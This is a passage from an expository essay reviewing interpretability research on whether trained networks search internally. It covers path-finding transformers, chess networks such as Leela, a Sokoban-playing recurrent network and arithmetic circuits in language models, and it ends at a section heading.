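None of this shows that training would produce either program. Percepta's published code compiles programs directly into weights, and Giannou and colleagues set their weights by hand. Tzamos writes at one point that the model "learns" its interpreter, but he also refers to the machinery that Percepta built to generate the weights.

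Pan and colleagues did train transformers, using written examples of their own search procedure. The trained transformers did well on formulas generated in new ways, but had trouble when the number of variables differed from those in training. Their success depended on examples that showed each guess and backtrack, so it leaves open whether a network would learn to search from problems and answers alone.

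## Small transformers trained to find paths

Several research groups have trained small transformers on problems and their answers, without showing them any search steps, and then examined the networks to see what procedure they had learned. Most groups chose path-finding because it has well-known methods they can look for, and because a program can generate as many new problems as they need, so the network can't rely on memorised answers. Each problem is a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with links between them (edges).

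### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a small transformer to find paths in trees of 16 vertices, where each vertex has at most two others directly below it. The input lists the edges, then the goal, which is at the end of a branch, and then the root, which is at the top. The transformer has to write the path from the root to the goal, one vertex per forward pass. The right first move may depend on a goal many levels down.

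The network had six layers, each with one attention head, and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

Suppose the root is R, the goal is G, and the tree includes the edges R–A, A–B and B–G. The first layer copies the upper vertex of each edge to the position of the lower one, so one position holds the whole edge. It also copies G to the last position in the input, where the network makes its prediction. In the second layer, attention at the last position finds the edge that ends in G and copies its upper vertex, B. The third layer finds the edge that ends in B and copies A, and the fourth finds R in the same way. The last position now holds the whole path, including A, the vertex after R. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining.

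They tested this by swapping the network's activity between trees. If the head in the third layer only supplies the vertex two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same vertex there. After these swaps, the network kept close to 100 per cent of its performance on paths of up to five edges. This is strong evidence, but the analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the bottom of the tree upwards. The network was trained on edges in random order, and the researchers made only preliminary checks of other orders.

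Six layers allow at most five steps of climbing, because the first layer assembles the edges. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other vertices at the same time and stores those paths at the positions of commas and other tokens it no longer needs. If the last position holds the path B–C–G and a comma's position holds A–E–B, a later layer can join them at B. When the researchers replaced the activity at these positions, predictions did not change for goals up to four edges away, hardly changed at five, and changed a lot for more distant goals.

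As a fallback, the network's last two layers also raise the score of each vertex directly below the current one, unless that vertex is a dead end. A vertex on the way to a distant goal can't be a dead end, so this rule removes some wrong answers without locating the goal.

Backward chaining is not candidate search, because every vertex in a tree except the root has exactly one vertex above it, so the climb never involves a choice. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) makes the same criticism of much of the theory on path-finding, which concentrates on trees, where there is little need for genuine search. The network climbs by applying one rule repeatedly, as Euclid's algorithm does. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a construction showing that a single layer is enough if the network may write down each step.

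The fallback is closer to candidate search. Probes can recover both the vertices below the current one and which of them are dead ends, and the scores favour those that are not. The model therefore has options and a way of evaluating them, though the evaluation is crude and ignores the goal.

### Spreading reachability through a graph

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used directed graphs without cycles, in which a vertex can have several incoming and several outgoing edges. Given the edges, a start and a goal, the network has to output only the next vertex on a path to the goal.

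The measure of difficulty is lookahead, the number of steps the network has to trace to identify the right branch. If the goal is five steps away but every wrong branch ends after two, the lookahead is two, because two steps are enough to rule out the wrong branches.

The researchers trained networks on several kinds of graph. In random graphs, the lookahead is nearly always one or two. In star graphs, separate arms lead out from the start. In "balanced" graphs, every lookahead is equally common, and extra vertices and edges remove shortcuts, such as identifying the start by looking for the only vertex with no incoming edge. All the networks had six layers with one head per layer and trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 vertices. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new graphs. The last five columns are for balanced graphs.

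| Trained on | Random graphs | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | 99 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 50 | 49 |
| Star graphs | 65 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 49 |

A score near 50 per cent at lookahead 20 is no better than guessing, because a graph with 41 vertices can have only two branches of that length.

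To extract the procedure, Saparov and colleagues took one problem at a time, set individual attention weights to zero or to a large value, and noted which changes lowered the score of the network's answer. For each weight that mattered, they replaced the label of one vertex in the input, or erased the position of one token, and checked whether the attention score changed. From this they learned which vertices the two positions connected by that weight held information about. They then kept only the operations that formed an unbroken chain from the input to the answer. The method does not require researchers to guess the algorithm in advance.

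The results suggest that the networks store a set of other vertices for each vertex, and that each layer enlarges this set by merging it with the set stored for one of its members. In some networks, the set contains vertices that can be reached from the vertex, and in others, vertices that lead to it.

Here is the backward version on a graph with six vertices and the edges A→B, B→C, C→F, A→D and D→E. The start is A and the goal is F. Each vertex begins with a set containing only itself.

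| Vertex | Set after one merge | Set after two merges |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| B | A, B | A, B |
| C | B, C | A, B, C |
| D | A, D | A, D |
| E | D, E | A, D, E |
| F | C, F | B, C, F |

From A, the network can move to B or D. After two merges, the set for F contains B but not D, so the answer is B. The second merge added the whole set already built for C to the set for F, which is the same doubling as in Merrill and Sabharwal's design. In one trained network, vertices merged with the vertex one step back in the first two layers, two steps back in the third and four steps back in the fourth, so the distance covered grew from one step to two, four and eight. Another network mixed forward and backward merging.

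Saparov and colleagues looked for an unbroken chain of merges in 2,000 problems. They found one in 92 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the type of problem, for the network trained on balanced graphs of every lookahead, and in at most 5 per cent for an untrained network. But they also found one in 88 per cent of lookahead-5 problems for the network trained on random graphs, which solved only 26 per cent of such problems. The chain can evidently be present when the answer is wrong, so the evidence that the sets grow is stronger than the evidence for how the network uses them to make a choice.

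Merging only spreads information about which vertices can be reached. A vertex merges only with vertices already in its set, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's hand-built network tests every possible midpoint between two points, including those that fail. If the account is right, the network chooses among options only at the end, when it picks one of the vertices next to the start, and it evaluates each as yes or no. The same weights work for any start and goal, so the network does meet the test of a changeable goal. It is therefore a better example of general-purpose search, within a narrow class of problems, than of comparing options.

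Later work supports the idea that reachability spreads in large jumps. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports that, in a simplified kind of transformer, the distance covered triples with each layer. Two layers handle pairs of vertices up to about 9 steps apart, and three layers about 27. Accuracy is above 99 per cent within this limit, but predictions are unreliable beyond it. Training produced a mixture of an algorithm and a heuristic.

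Repeating the same layers also does not guarantee an orderly procedure, such as taking one step of a route per loop. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes looped transformers that have to follow a route for eight steps. When the researchers read out a prediction after every loop, they found that the networks reached the same answer through different sequences of intermediate predictions.

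### Larger graphs, larger networks and written steps

Training becomes much less reliable as graphs grow. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 models for each maximum graph size, from 9 to 49 vertices, starting each from different random weights. Among eight-layer models trained on 236 million examples, the share that learned the task fell from most to almost none. The error of the best successful run also rose with graph size.

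Larger networks did not help. The researchers compared networks with 0.9 million to 60.4 million weights on graphs of up to 31 vertices. The larger ones reached an early plateau sooner but did not get past it with less training. The difficulty also remained when the researchers replaced the edges with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" and asked for the next step in a proof.

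The researchers then let networks search in steps. Depth-first search follows a branch until it ends, then goes back to the most recent vertex with an unexplored branch. The network received the graph and the vertices visited so far, and had to predict the next one. Three layers were enough for this at every size tested, but training still became harder as the graphs grew, and adding weights did not make it easier.

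Going back many vertices was particularly difficult. A seven-layer network was right only 15 per cent of the time when it had to go back 15 vertices. Inserting blank tokens at random between the visited vertices in the training examples raised its accuracy to 87 per cent, but did not solve the problem of larger graphs.

Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training. This goes further than their evidence supports. Their largest network is tiny compared with language models, and they acknowledge that much larger networks, or training that starts with easy problems, might succeed.

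A transformer can also pass a whole vector from one step to the next instead of a written token. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) constructs, without training, a two-layer transformer in which a single vector represents every vertex within a certain number of steps of the start. The network then receives two possible destinations and picks the one with the stronger signal in that vector.

### Choosing the nearest edge

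In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths in graphs with up to ten vertices and two-way edges. They found no sign of the standard algorithms. The best network was right on 99.42 per cent of graphs it had not seen in training, while networks with one layer could not learn the task.

Cohen and colleagues think the first layer gives each edge a position in space, so that edges a few steps apart in the graph lie close together. In the second layer, some attention heads attend to edges at the current vertex and others to edges at the target. The network then chooses the edge at the current vertex that lies nearest to an edge at the target.

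The positions resemble those from a standard method called spectral decomposition. First, one draws a new graph, the line graph, with a point for each edge of the original and a link between any two edges that share a vertex. If *A* is the table of links in the line graph and *D* lists how many links each point has, the normalised Laplacian is

*I* − *D*^(−1/2) *A* *D*^(−1/2).

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the lists of numbers that it only scales. Those with the smallest positive eigenvalues change gradually across the graph, so they can serve as coordinates.

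In the path X–S–Y–T, suppose S is the current vertex and T is the target. The line graph has three points in a row, one for each edge, and the first useful eigenvector places X–S at 0.71, S–Y at 0 and Y–T at −0.71. Of the two edges at S, S–Y is nearer to Y–T, the only edge at T, so the next vertex is Y.

Cohen and colleagues wrote an ordinary program that works this way, and it solved 99.32 per cent of the test problems. The distances between edges inside one of the networks also correlated with the spectral distances, at 0.92. But this evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not swap or alter the positions to see whether the network's choice changed.

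The researchers did make one successful prediction. A ten-vertex graph can have 45 edges, so the network's vectors should need more than 45 numbers to hold all the positions. Networks with vectors of 64 numbers learned the task, while those with 32 learned it only when the graphs had 25 edges or fewer. This supports the account, though a network with small vectors might fail for other reasons.

If the account is right, this network is closer to candidate search than the one that merges sets. It treats the edges at the current vertex as candidates, evaluates each by its distance to the target, and picks the one with the lowest distance. It does not trace any route to its end. Like A*, it estimates the remaining distance, but it does not explore. Its mistakes fit this description, since they tend to occur when many other paths are almost as short as the best one.

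A graph neural network, in which vertices pass messages to their neighbours, can compare scored routes more explicitly. *MINAR* (2026) extracts the Bellman-Ford algorithm from a trained network of this kind. In this algorithm, each vertex keeps the shortest distance found so far and replaces it when a route through a neighbour is shorter. Transformers are not built around such messages, so the result does not apply to them directly.

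### Why star graphs defeat ordinary training

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a simple path-finding task that transformers fail. A star graph has several arms of equal length, with the goal at the end of one of them, and the network has to write the path from the center outwards. The easiest method is to trace the arm back from the goal, as Brinkmann's network does. After training on 200,000 star graphs, the networks got every training example right, but on new graphs they chose the right arm no more often than by guessing, which is one time in five when there are five arms.

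The cause is that a language model in training sees the correct earlier tokens of an answer as it learns to predict each next one. Once it has seen the first vertex of the right arm, it can find each later vertex by looking up a single edge. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

The network can then learn to look ahead only from predicting the first vertex, which gives it very little guidance. To predict that vertex correctly, it has to chain several correct operations, and getting all but one right is no better than getting none right. For example, with ten possible operations at each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations, and perhaps only one works.

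Three experiments support this explanation. When the researchers started the answer with the first vertex of a random arm, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, regardless of the goal. Networks trained to write the path backwards from the goal learned the task. When the researchers replaced the correct earlier tokens with blanks during training, the networks usually failed to learn the task, but they succeeded on some easier graphs, where they learned the vertices nearest the goal first.

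The failure therefore comes from the training, not from a limit on what a transformer can compute. The network that Saparov and colleagues trained on star graphs solved nearly all of them, although its training answers contained only the first vertex. It had over 4,000 times as many examples, with arms of many different lengths. It may have learned the first steps of a procedure from the short arms and then extended that procedure to longer ones.

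Networks can also solve star graphs without tracing any arm. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network on a single star graph and left the graph out of the input, so the network had to memorise its edges. They also trained it on paths to some of the endpoints, then asked for paths to others. It succeeded even when the graph was massive.

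Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the network gave the vertices positions that reflect their distances across the whole graph, including between vertices that never appeared together in training. It can therefore find the right arm in roughly one step, whereas a network that stored the edges as separate facts would need to chain many lookups to find the first vertex. The one-step method is amortised computation, because the network already related distant vertices during training. It is neither a plain lookup table nor a search, so evidence against one of those is not necessarily evidence for the other.

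### Mazes

A maze is also a graph, with squares for vertices and openings for edges. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) reports that small transformers trained on mazes form an internal map. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) examines two six-layer networks, each with about 19 million weights, that solve 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of their mazes. Attention heads in the first layer gather information about which squares connect, and altering the resulting features affects what the networks do.

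A network can have a map that is useful for search without comparing routes on it. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes transformers that learn to reach a reward in grids and branching mazes from a record of earlier exploration. The researchers tested whether the networks used information about the places between the current position and the goal, and whether removing the record of those places made a difference. They concluded that the networks did not rely on planning a path.

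Other researchers have explicitly taught transformers to search. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) describes transformers trained on written records of A* in mazes of 30 by 30 squares, which list the squares that A* considers and their costs. Cohen and colleagues report that earlier networks trained on such records often searched fewer squares than A* itself. The records contain both candidates and evaluations, but the search is in the written text, and the networks learned it from examples.

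### From chosen tasks to ordinary text

These experiments show that training can produce a multi-step procedure inside a forward pass, including one that works for new graphs and goals. The approximation theorems leave that question open. The experiments provide much less evidence about language models, because the researchers chose tasks that need such a procedure and often removed other ways to solve them. Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether models trained on natural language would use similar mechanisms, even for the tree problem they studied.

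The network trained on random graphs was right 99 per cent of the time on graphs like those in its training, but it failed once the lookahead reached five, because such problems had been too rare there to learn from. Ordinary text may resemble the random graphs more than the balanced ones, since most words are fairly predictable without looking far ahead. But text is also far more varied than any of these tasks, and language models are far larger than these networks, so they may learn procedures that the small ones did not.

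Success at path-finding also wouldn't show whether transformers search or only compute. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested general-purpose models on pictures of mazes, and GPT-5.5 solved 96 per cent of the mazes. The models turned each picture into a grid of tokens and then worked through possible paths in writing, often over thousands of tokens. They stopped when a path was too long to fit in the space they had.

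## Looking inside networks that play chess and Sokoban

Some transformers play very strong chess without an external search program, and at least one uses a single forward pass per move. A good move often depends on how the opponent can reply, so these networks must either choose well without looking ahead or do some looking ahead within their layers.

### Grandmaster-level play "without search"

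In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, trained transformers to imitate Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion training examples, which would have taken Stockfish about 24 years to evaluate one at a time.

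Their largest transformer has 270 million weights and 16 layers. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which the researchers count as grandmaster level, and solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Memorised positions can't explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

The transformer's rating against other programs was only 2299. One possible reason is that people tend to resign lost games while programs play on, and the transformer is surprisingly bad at finishing won games. When several moves all look completely winning, it may switch between plans and never deliver checkmate. For the games on Lichess, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the Lichess rating partly reflects Stockfish's choices. The network's input is also limited to the current position,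 so it can't detect when it is about to draw by repeating an earlier one.

The paper's first title was "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search". "Without search" means that no program explores sequences of future moves during a game, which leaves open what happens inside the network. The program around the network runs it once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. By the definition used here, this is candidate search one move deep. The researchers also trained a version that picks a move in a single pass. Among small models, this version solved 65.7 per cent of puzzles, compared with 83.3 per cent for the version that scores each move, though much of the gap seems to be because it had fewer training examples.

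Ruoss and colleagues also call their method amortised planning, because Stockfish searched in advance and the network learned to predict the results. The noughts and crosses table relied on earlier searching too, but it worked only for positions it contained, whereas this network handles new ones.

They also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on it. Each has a policy output, which gives every move a probability, and a value output, which estimates who will win. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each program solved.

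| Program | Policy output alone | Value output alone | Tree search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 56.1 | 82.0 | 95.6 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 88.6 | 95.9 | 99.6 |

To choose a move with the value output, a program has to compare the positions that different moves lead to. This comparison may not explain the whole gain, because the two outputs are trained on different targets. Still, a single pass does not fully replace an explicit search, whatever it does internally.

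### A future move inside the Leela network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied what happens inside one of Leela's networks when it chooses a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It learned by imitating the results of Leela's tree search, but the researchers ran it without that search. It scores each move using only the final vectors at the piece's starting and landing squares.

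Many positions don't require look-ahead, so the researchers selected difficult ones. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. They kept only the puzzles that the main network solved and a weaker Leela network didn't, which left about 22,500.

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. The knight move looks like a mistake unless one considers the rook move. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store information about the rook move at its destination square, h4.

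They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activity from the run on the changed board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

In layer 10, doing this at the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no obvious role averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. In later layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most, as expected if information about the third move had been transferred to that square.

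One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry some of this information. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. The researchers set to zero the one weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to about 18 per cent. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

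Other heads follow the way pieces move. A "knight head", for example, connects squares a knight's move apart. The researchers found 78 such heads for knights, bishops and rooks, and suspected that the network uses them to work out what a piece could do after a future move. To test this, they took the piece that would make the third move and blocked its heads from carrying information out of the square where it would land. In 60 per cent of puzzles with longer lines, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece had little effect.

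Finally, they trained a probe to identify the third move from the network's activity. It was 92 per cent accurate, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The probe and the interventions both support the claim that the network represents a move two turns ahead and uses it to choose the present one.

But a network could do this for one expected line without comparing it with any other. For example, it might recognise the knight sacrifice and rook checkmate as a single pattern and never consider a different first move. Jenner and colleagues make the same distinction and acknowledge that they did not test whether the network compares lines, which they say might be called search. Their results are only early evidence of the first sign of candidate search, because they found one candidate and a search needs several.

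### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) followed the best line further in the same network. Changing activity at the landing square of the fifth move often affected the first move, and a probe could still recover a little information about the seventh. The effects depended heavily on the pattern of moves and were strongest when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to. The head that Jenner and colleagues found in layer 12 mattered most when the line ended in checkmate. Another head in that layer seemed to play a similar role in longer lines without checkmate.

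This variation fits a collection of specialised mechanisms better than one general procedure. Cruz also found some generality, as the head in layer 12 responded to similar patterns whether they occurred early or late in a line.

Cruz then looked at 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about a half. Disturbing the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This is evidence that the network represents both lines and that each affects its choice.

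This result is weaker evidence that the network compares the two moves. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of one move raises the probability of the rest. Two sets of heuristics, one supporting each move, would produce the same result. Cruz also concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how separately a newer Leela network handles alternative moves. They broke its activity down into features that each respond to something specific, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. They then removed features one at a time to find the 100 with the most influence on each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7 per cent of the features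 in the two sets combined. Two random sets would share fewer than one.

The features for one move also had little influence on those for the other. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, the average effect of one feature on another was 67 per cent when both belonged to the same move and 2 per cent when they belonged to different moves. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The result suggests that the network processes its top moves largely separately and weighs them against each other mainly at the end, when it turns their scores into probabilities.

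One of their examples resembles the patching test proposed earlier for noughts and crosses. White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, and the network gives this move a probability of 28.8 per cent. An enemy rook defends the neighbouring square g7 but not h7. When the researchers copied the feature for the rook's defence from g7 to h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3 per cent. The probability the network gives the move therefore depends on whether the opponent could defend against it.

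However, the network's top choice in this position was a different move, with a probability of 35.8 per cent, so it missed a checkmate in one. Any program that tried each legal move would have found it. Removing a white pawn with no obvious role in the checkmate raised the probability of the queen move to 91.7 per cent, which is a sign of competing heuristics.

The network therefore shows the first three signs of candidate search in a loose sense, because it represents several moves, scores them taking some of their consequences into account, and chooses by the scores. There is no good evidence that it compares moves partway through the pass as well as at the output.

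### Correct moves that the network abandons

The Leela network sometimes finds the right move and then plays another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, took the activity after each layer of the network that Jenner studied and fed it directly into the output stage. This showed which move the network would have chosen at that point. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not.

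The network showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles too. The landing square of the third move still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network solved. The correct move was usually a sacrifice, and the network tended to play a quieter move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but not in these puzzles. To test this, they altered activity near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, though the network failed 129 that it had solved before.

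The researchers ran the network separately on the position after the correct move and the position after the move it had chosen. In 97 per cent of the abandoned puzzles, the network's value output rated the first position higher. A program that ran the network on both positions and compared the values would nearly always have ranked the correct move higher. The single pass evidently doesn't make this comparison reliably, even though the same weights can evaluate both positions when each is given as input.

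This is close to the mixture of heuristics and fragments of look-ahead that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted. It is also a reason to be careful about inferring a network's behaviour from its mechanism, since a network may contain a working look-ahead procedure and still play a move the procedure does not support.

Changing the rules or goals can show how flexible such a network is. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer trained to imitate chess moves, then tested on unfamiliar positions and variants. It reliably made legal moves, but only partly adapted its strategy to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and to Horde, in which one side has a large crowd of pawns. Programs with explicit search adapted better. Against people on Lichess, though, the transformer played Chess960 nearly as well as standard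 chess. These results are some evidence of general knowledge about how pieces move, but only weak evidence of general-purpose search.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The clearest evidence of competing plans comes from networks that are not transformers. In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Several groups have studied a recurrent network called DRC that plays this game, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. The network applies its three layers three times before each move and keeps its internal state from one move to the next. It learned by trial and error, without a search program or a separate model of the game.

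In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some cases, the network formed a short route, then replaced it with a longer one when the short one turned out to be blocked.

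The researchers then altered these plans. They designed 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. The network chose the short route by default, so they changed its activity to mark the squares on that route as never used and to point the first step along the long one. Depending on the layer, the player then took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, and the box took the long route in 56 to 81 per cent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in about 30 per cent of cases for the player and 4 to 32 per cent for the box.

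In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy. But they distinguish having a plan from searching, which they define much like candidate search. They couldn't find a value for each plan inside the network, or a place where it compared such values, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search in this sense.

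A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, some of the same researchers (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gave a more detailed account of how the network builds its plans. They found that particular numbers in its internal state correspond directly to future moves. For example, one is high at each square from which a box will be pushed right, and another is high at each square from which a box will be pushed down. The researchers could therefore read the plan without a probe.

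The weights also show how the plan grows. If the network plans to push a box right from one square, the weights also raise the number for "right" at the next square, where the box will arrive. Other weights let the route turn a corner. When a route runs into a wall, a negative number appears at the obstacle, and the same weights carry it back along the route. This erases the last few steps and lets another route develop, which is a form of backtracking. Where routes conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the others.

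Erasing the stored values of the 59 channels that hold routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing those of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. In another test, the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. A network trained only on 10-by-10 grids could then solve a 40-by-40 level because it could maintain longer routes.

This mechanism makes the 2024 conclusion look too cautious. The routes are candidates, the size of a route's numbers acts as its score, and competition between the routes determines which one the network follows. It is still unclear whether a route scores high because it leads to a good outcome or merely because it is short and easy to extend. Even so, the network meets the first three signs of candidate search better than Leela does. It also uses the same mechanism for new arrangements of boxes and targets,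 though the goal is always the same.

### What recurrence adds

A recurrent network can do more computation on a hard problem. Taufeeque and colleagues made the Sokoban network wait for six steps before its first move, and its success rate rose by 4.7 per cent. Each step applies three layers three times, so the wait added 54 layer applications but no weights. The gain was larger on levels with longer solutions, and the network's plans became longer and more accurate during the wait. Without the extra time, the network sometimes pushed its first box too early and made the level unsolvable.

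The network also learned to gain extra computing time by sometimes walking in circles before a push that it can't undo. Its plans change 60 per cent faster while it circles. The benefit of waiting did not depend on how many positions A* would have to examine in a level, so the network probably isn't running anything very similar to A*.

The Leela network has no comparable option because it applies 15 layers to every position and keeps nothing for the next move. Like any ordinary transformer, it would also have to learn a repeated step separately in each layer. The Sokoban network learns the step that extends a route only once and can repeat it until the route is complete. One advantage of a transformer is that attention can connect any two squares within a single layer, while the Sokoban network extends its routes mostly one square at a time.

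However, a network can represent a plan without recurrence. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. both also report evidence of plans in a Sokoban-playing ResNet, a feedforward network that applies each layer once. Most of Taufeeque et al.'s other findings about the recurrent network did not carry over to the ResNet.

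## Calculating or looking up: arithmetic in language models

The three-step argument compares a transformer to a calculator, so arithmetic is a natural test of the argument. Language models can often add and subtract small numbers in a single forward pass, and researchers have traced how several of them do it.

### How a calculator gets its answers

A calculator holds each number in binary in a register, a small piece of memory. To add two numbers, a chain of circuits works through the digits from right to left. Each circuit adds one digit from each number and the carry from the previous circuit, then outputs a digit of the sum and passes a new carry to the next circuit. In decimal, the same method adds 36 and 59 by first adding 6 and 9 to get 15, then writing 5 and carrying 1. It then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the sum is 95. Boykis notes in Normcore Tech that basic calculators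 build their other operations from addition, with multiplication as repeated addition and division as repeated subtraction.

Division can involve trial and error. To divide 156 by 12, a calculator can start by subtracting 120, which leaves 36. Subtracting 120 again gives −84, so it adds 120 back and writes 1 as the first digit. It then subtracts 12 three times to reach 0. A fourth subtraction gives −12, so it adds 12 back and writes 3 as the second digit, which makes the answer 13.

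Other functions need repeated refinement. If *x* is a guess at the square root of *N*, the average of *x* and *N*/*x* is usually a better guess. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, close to the true value of 1.41421. For sines and cosines, many calculators use Volder's algorithm, which turns an arrow by fixed angles from a short stored table (45°, 26.6°, 14.0°, 7.1° and so on), always towards the target angle. For a target of 30°, the arrow points to 45°, then 18.4°, 32.5°, 25.3° and 28.9°. After enough steps, the coordinates of its tip give the cosine and sine, apart from a known scaling factor.

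To find each digit of a quotient, a calculator that divides by trial subtraction tests 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keeps the last one that fits, which is a very small candidate search. Volder's algorithm is closer to what Demski calls control, because each rotation corrects the previous error and the calculator never compares alternatives. The algorithm also looks up its angles in a table.

### A collection of rules

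Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the digits separately as a calculator does.

Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position. Feed-forward networks in the second half of the model then produce the answer there. In the smaller Llama, a probe could read the answer accurately only from about layer 16 of 32 onward, and roughly 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

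Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One becomes active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. Rules like these could together produce an exact answer. Suppose a second group of neurons raises the scores of numbers between 140 and 165, and a third raises the scores of numbers that end in 8. Only 158 satisfies all three rules, so it gets the highest total score.

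Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still contributed to the right answer. Switching off neurons from several relevant rules at once reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number from irrelevant rules.

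The model's mistakes also fit this account. The problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than the others, but those neurons raised the score of the correct answer by less. An adding circuit would not be weaker on some problems than on others, because it treats every pair of digits the same way.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". This evidence suggests that the models don't search either, because each rule is a heuristic and the models compare possible answers only through the final scores. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves and that a model that receives its numbers digit by digit might work differently.

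### Numbers on a helix

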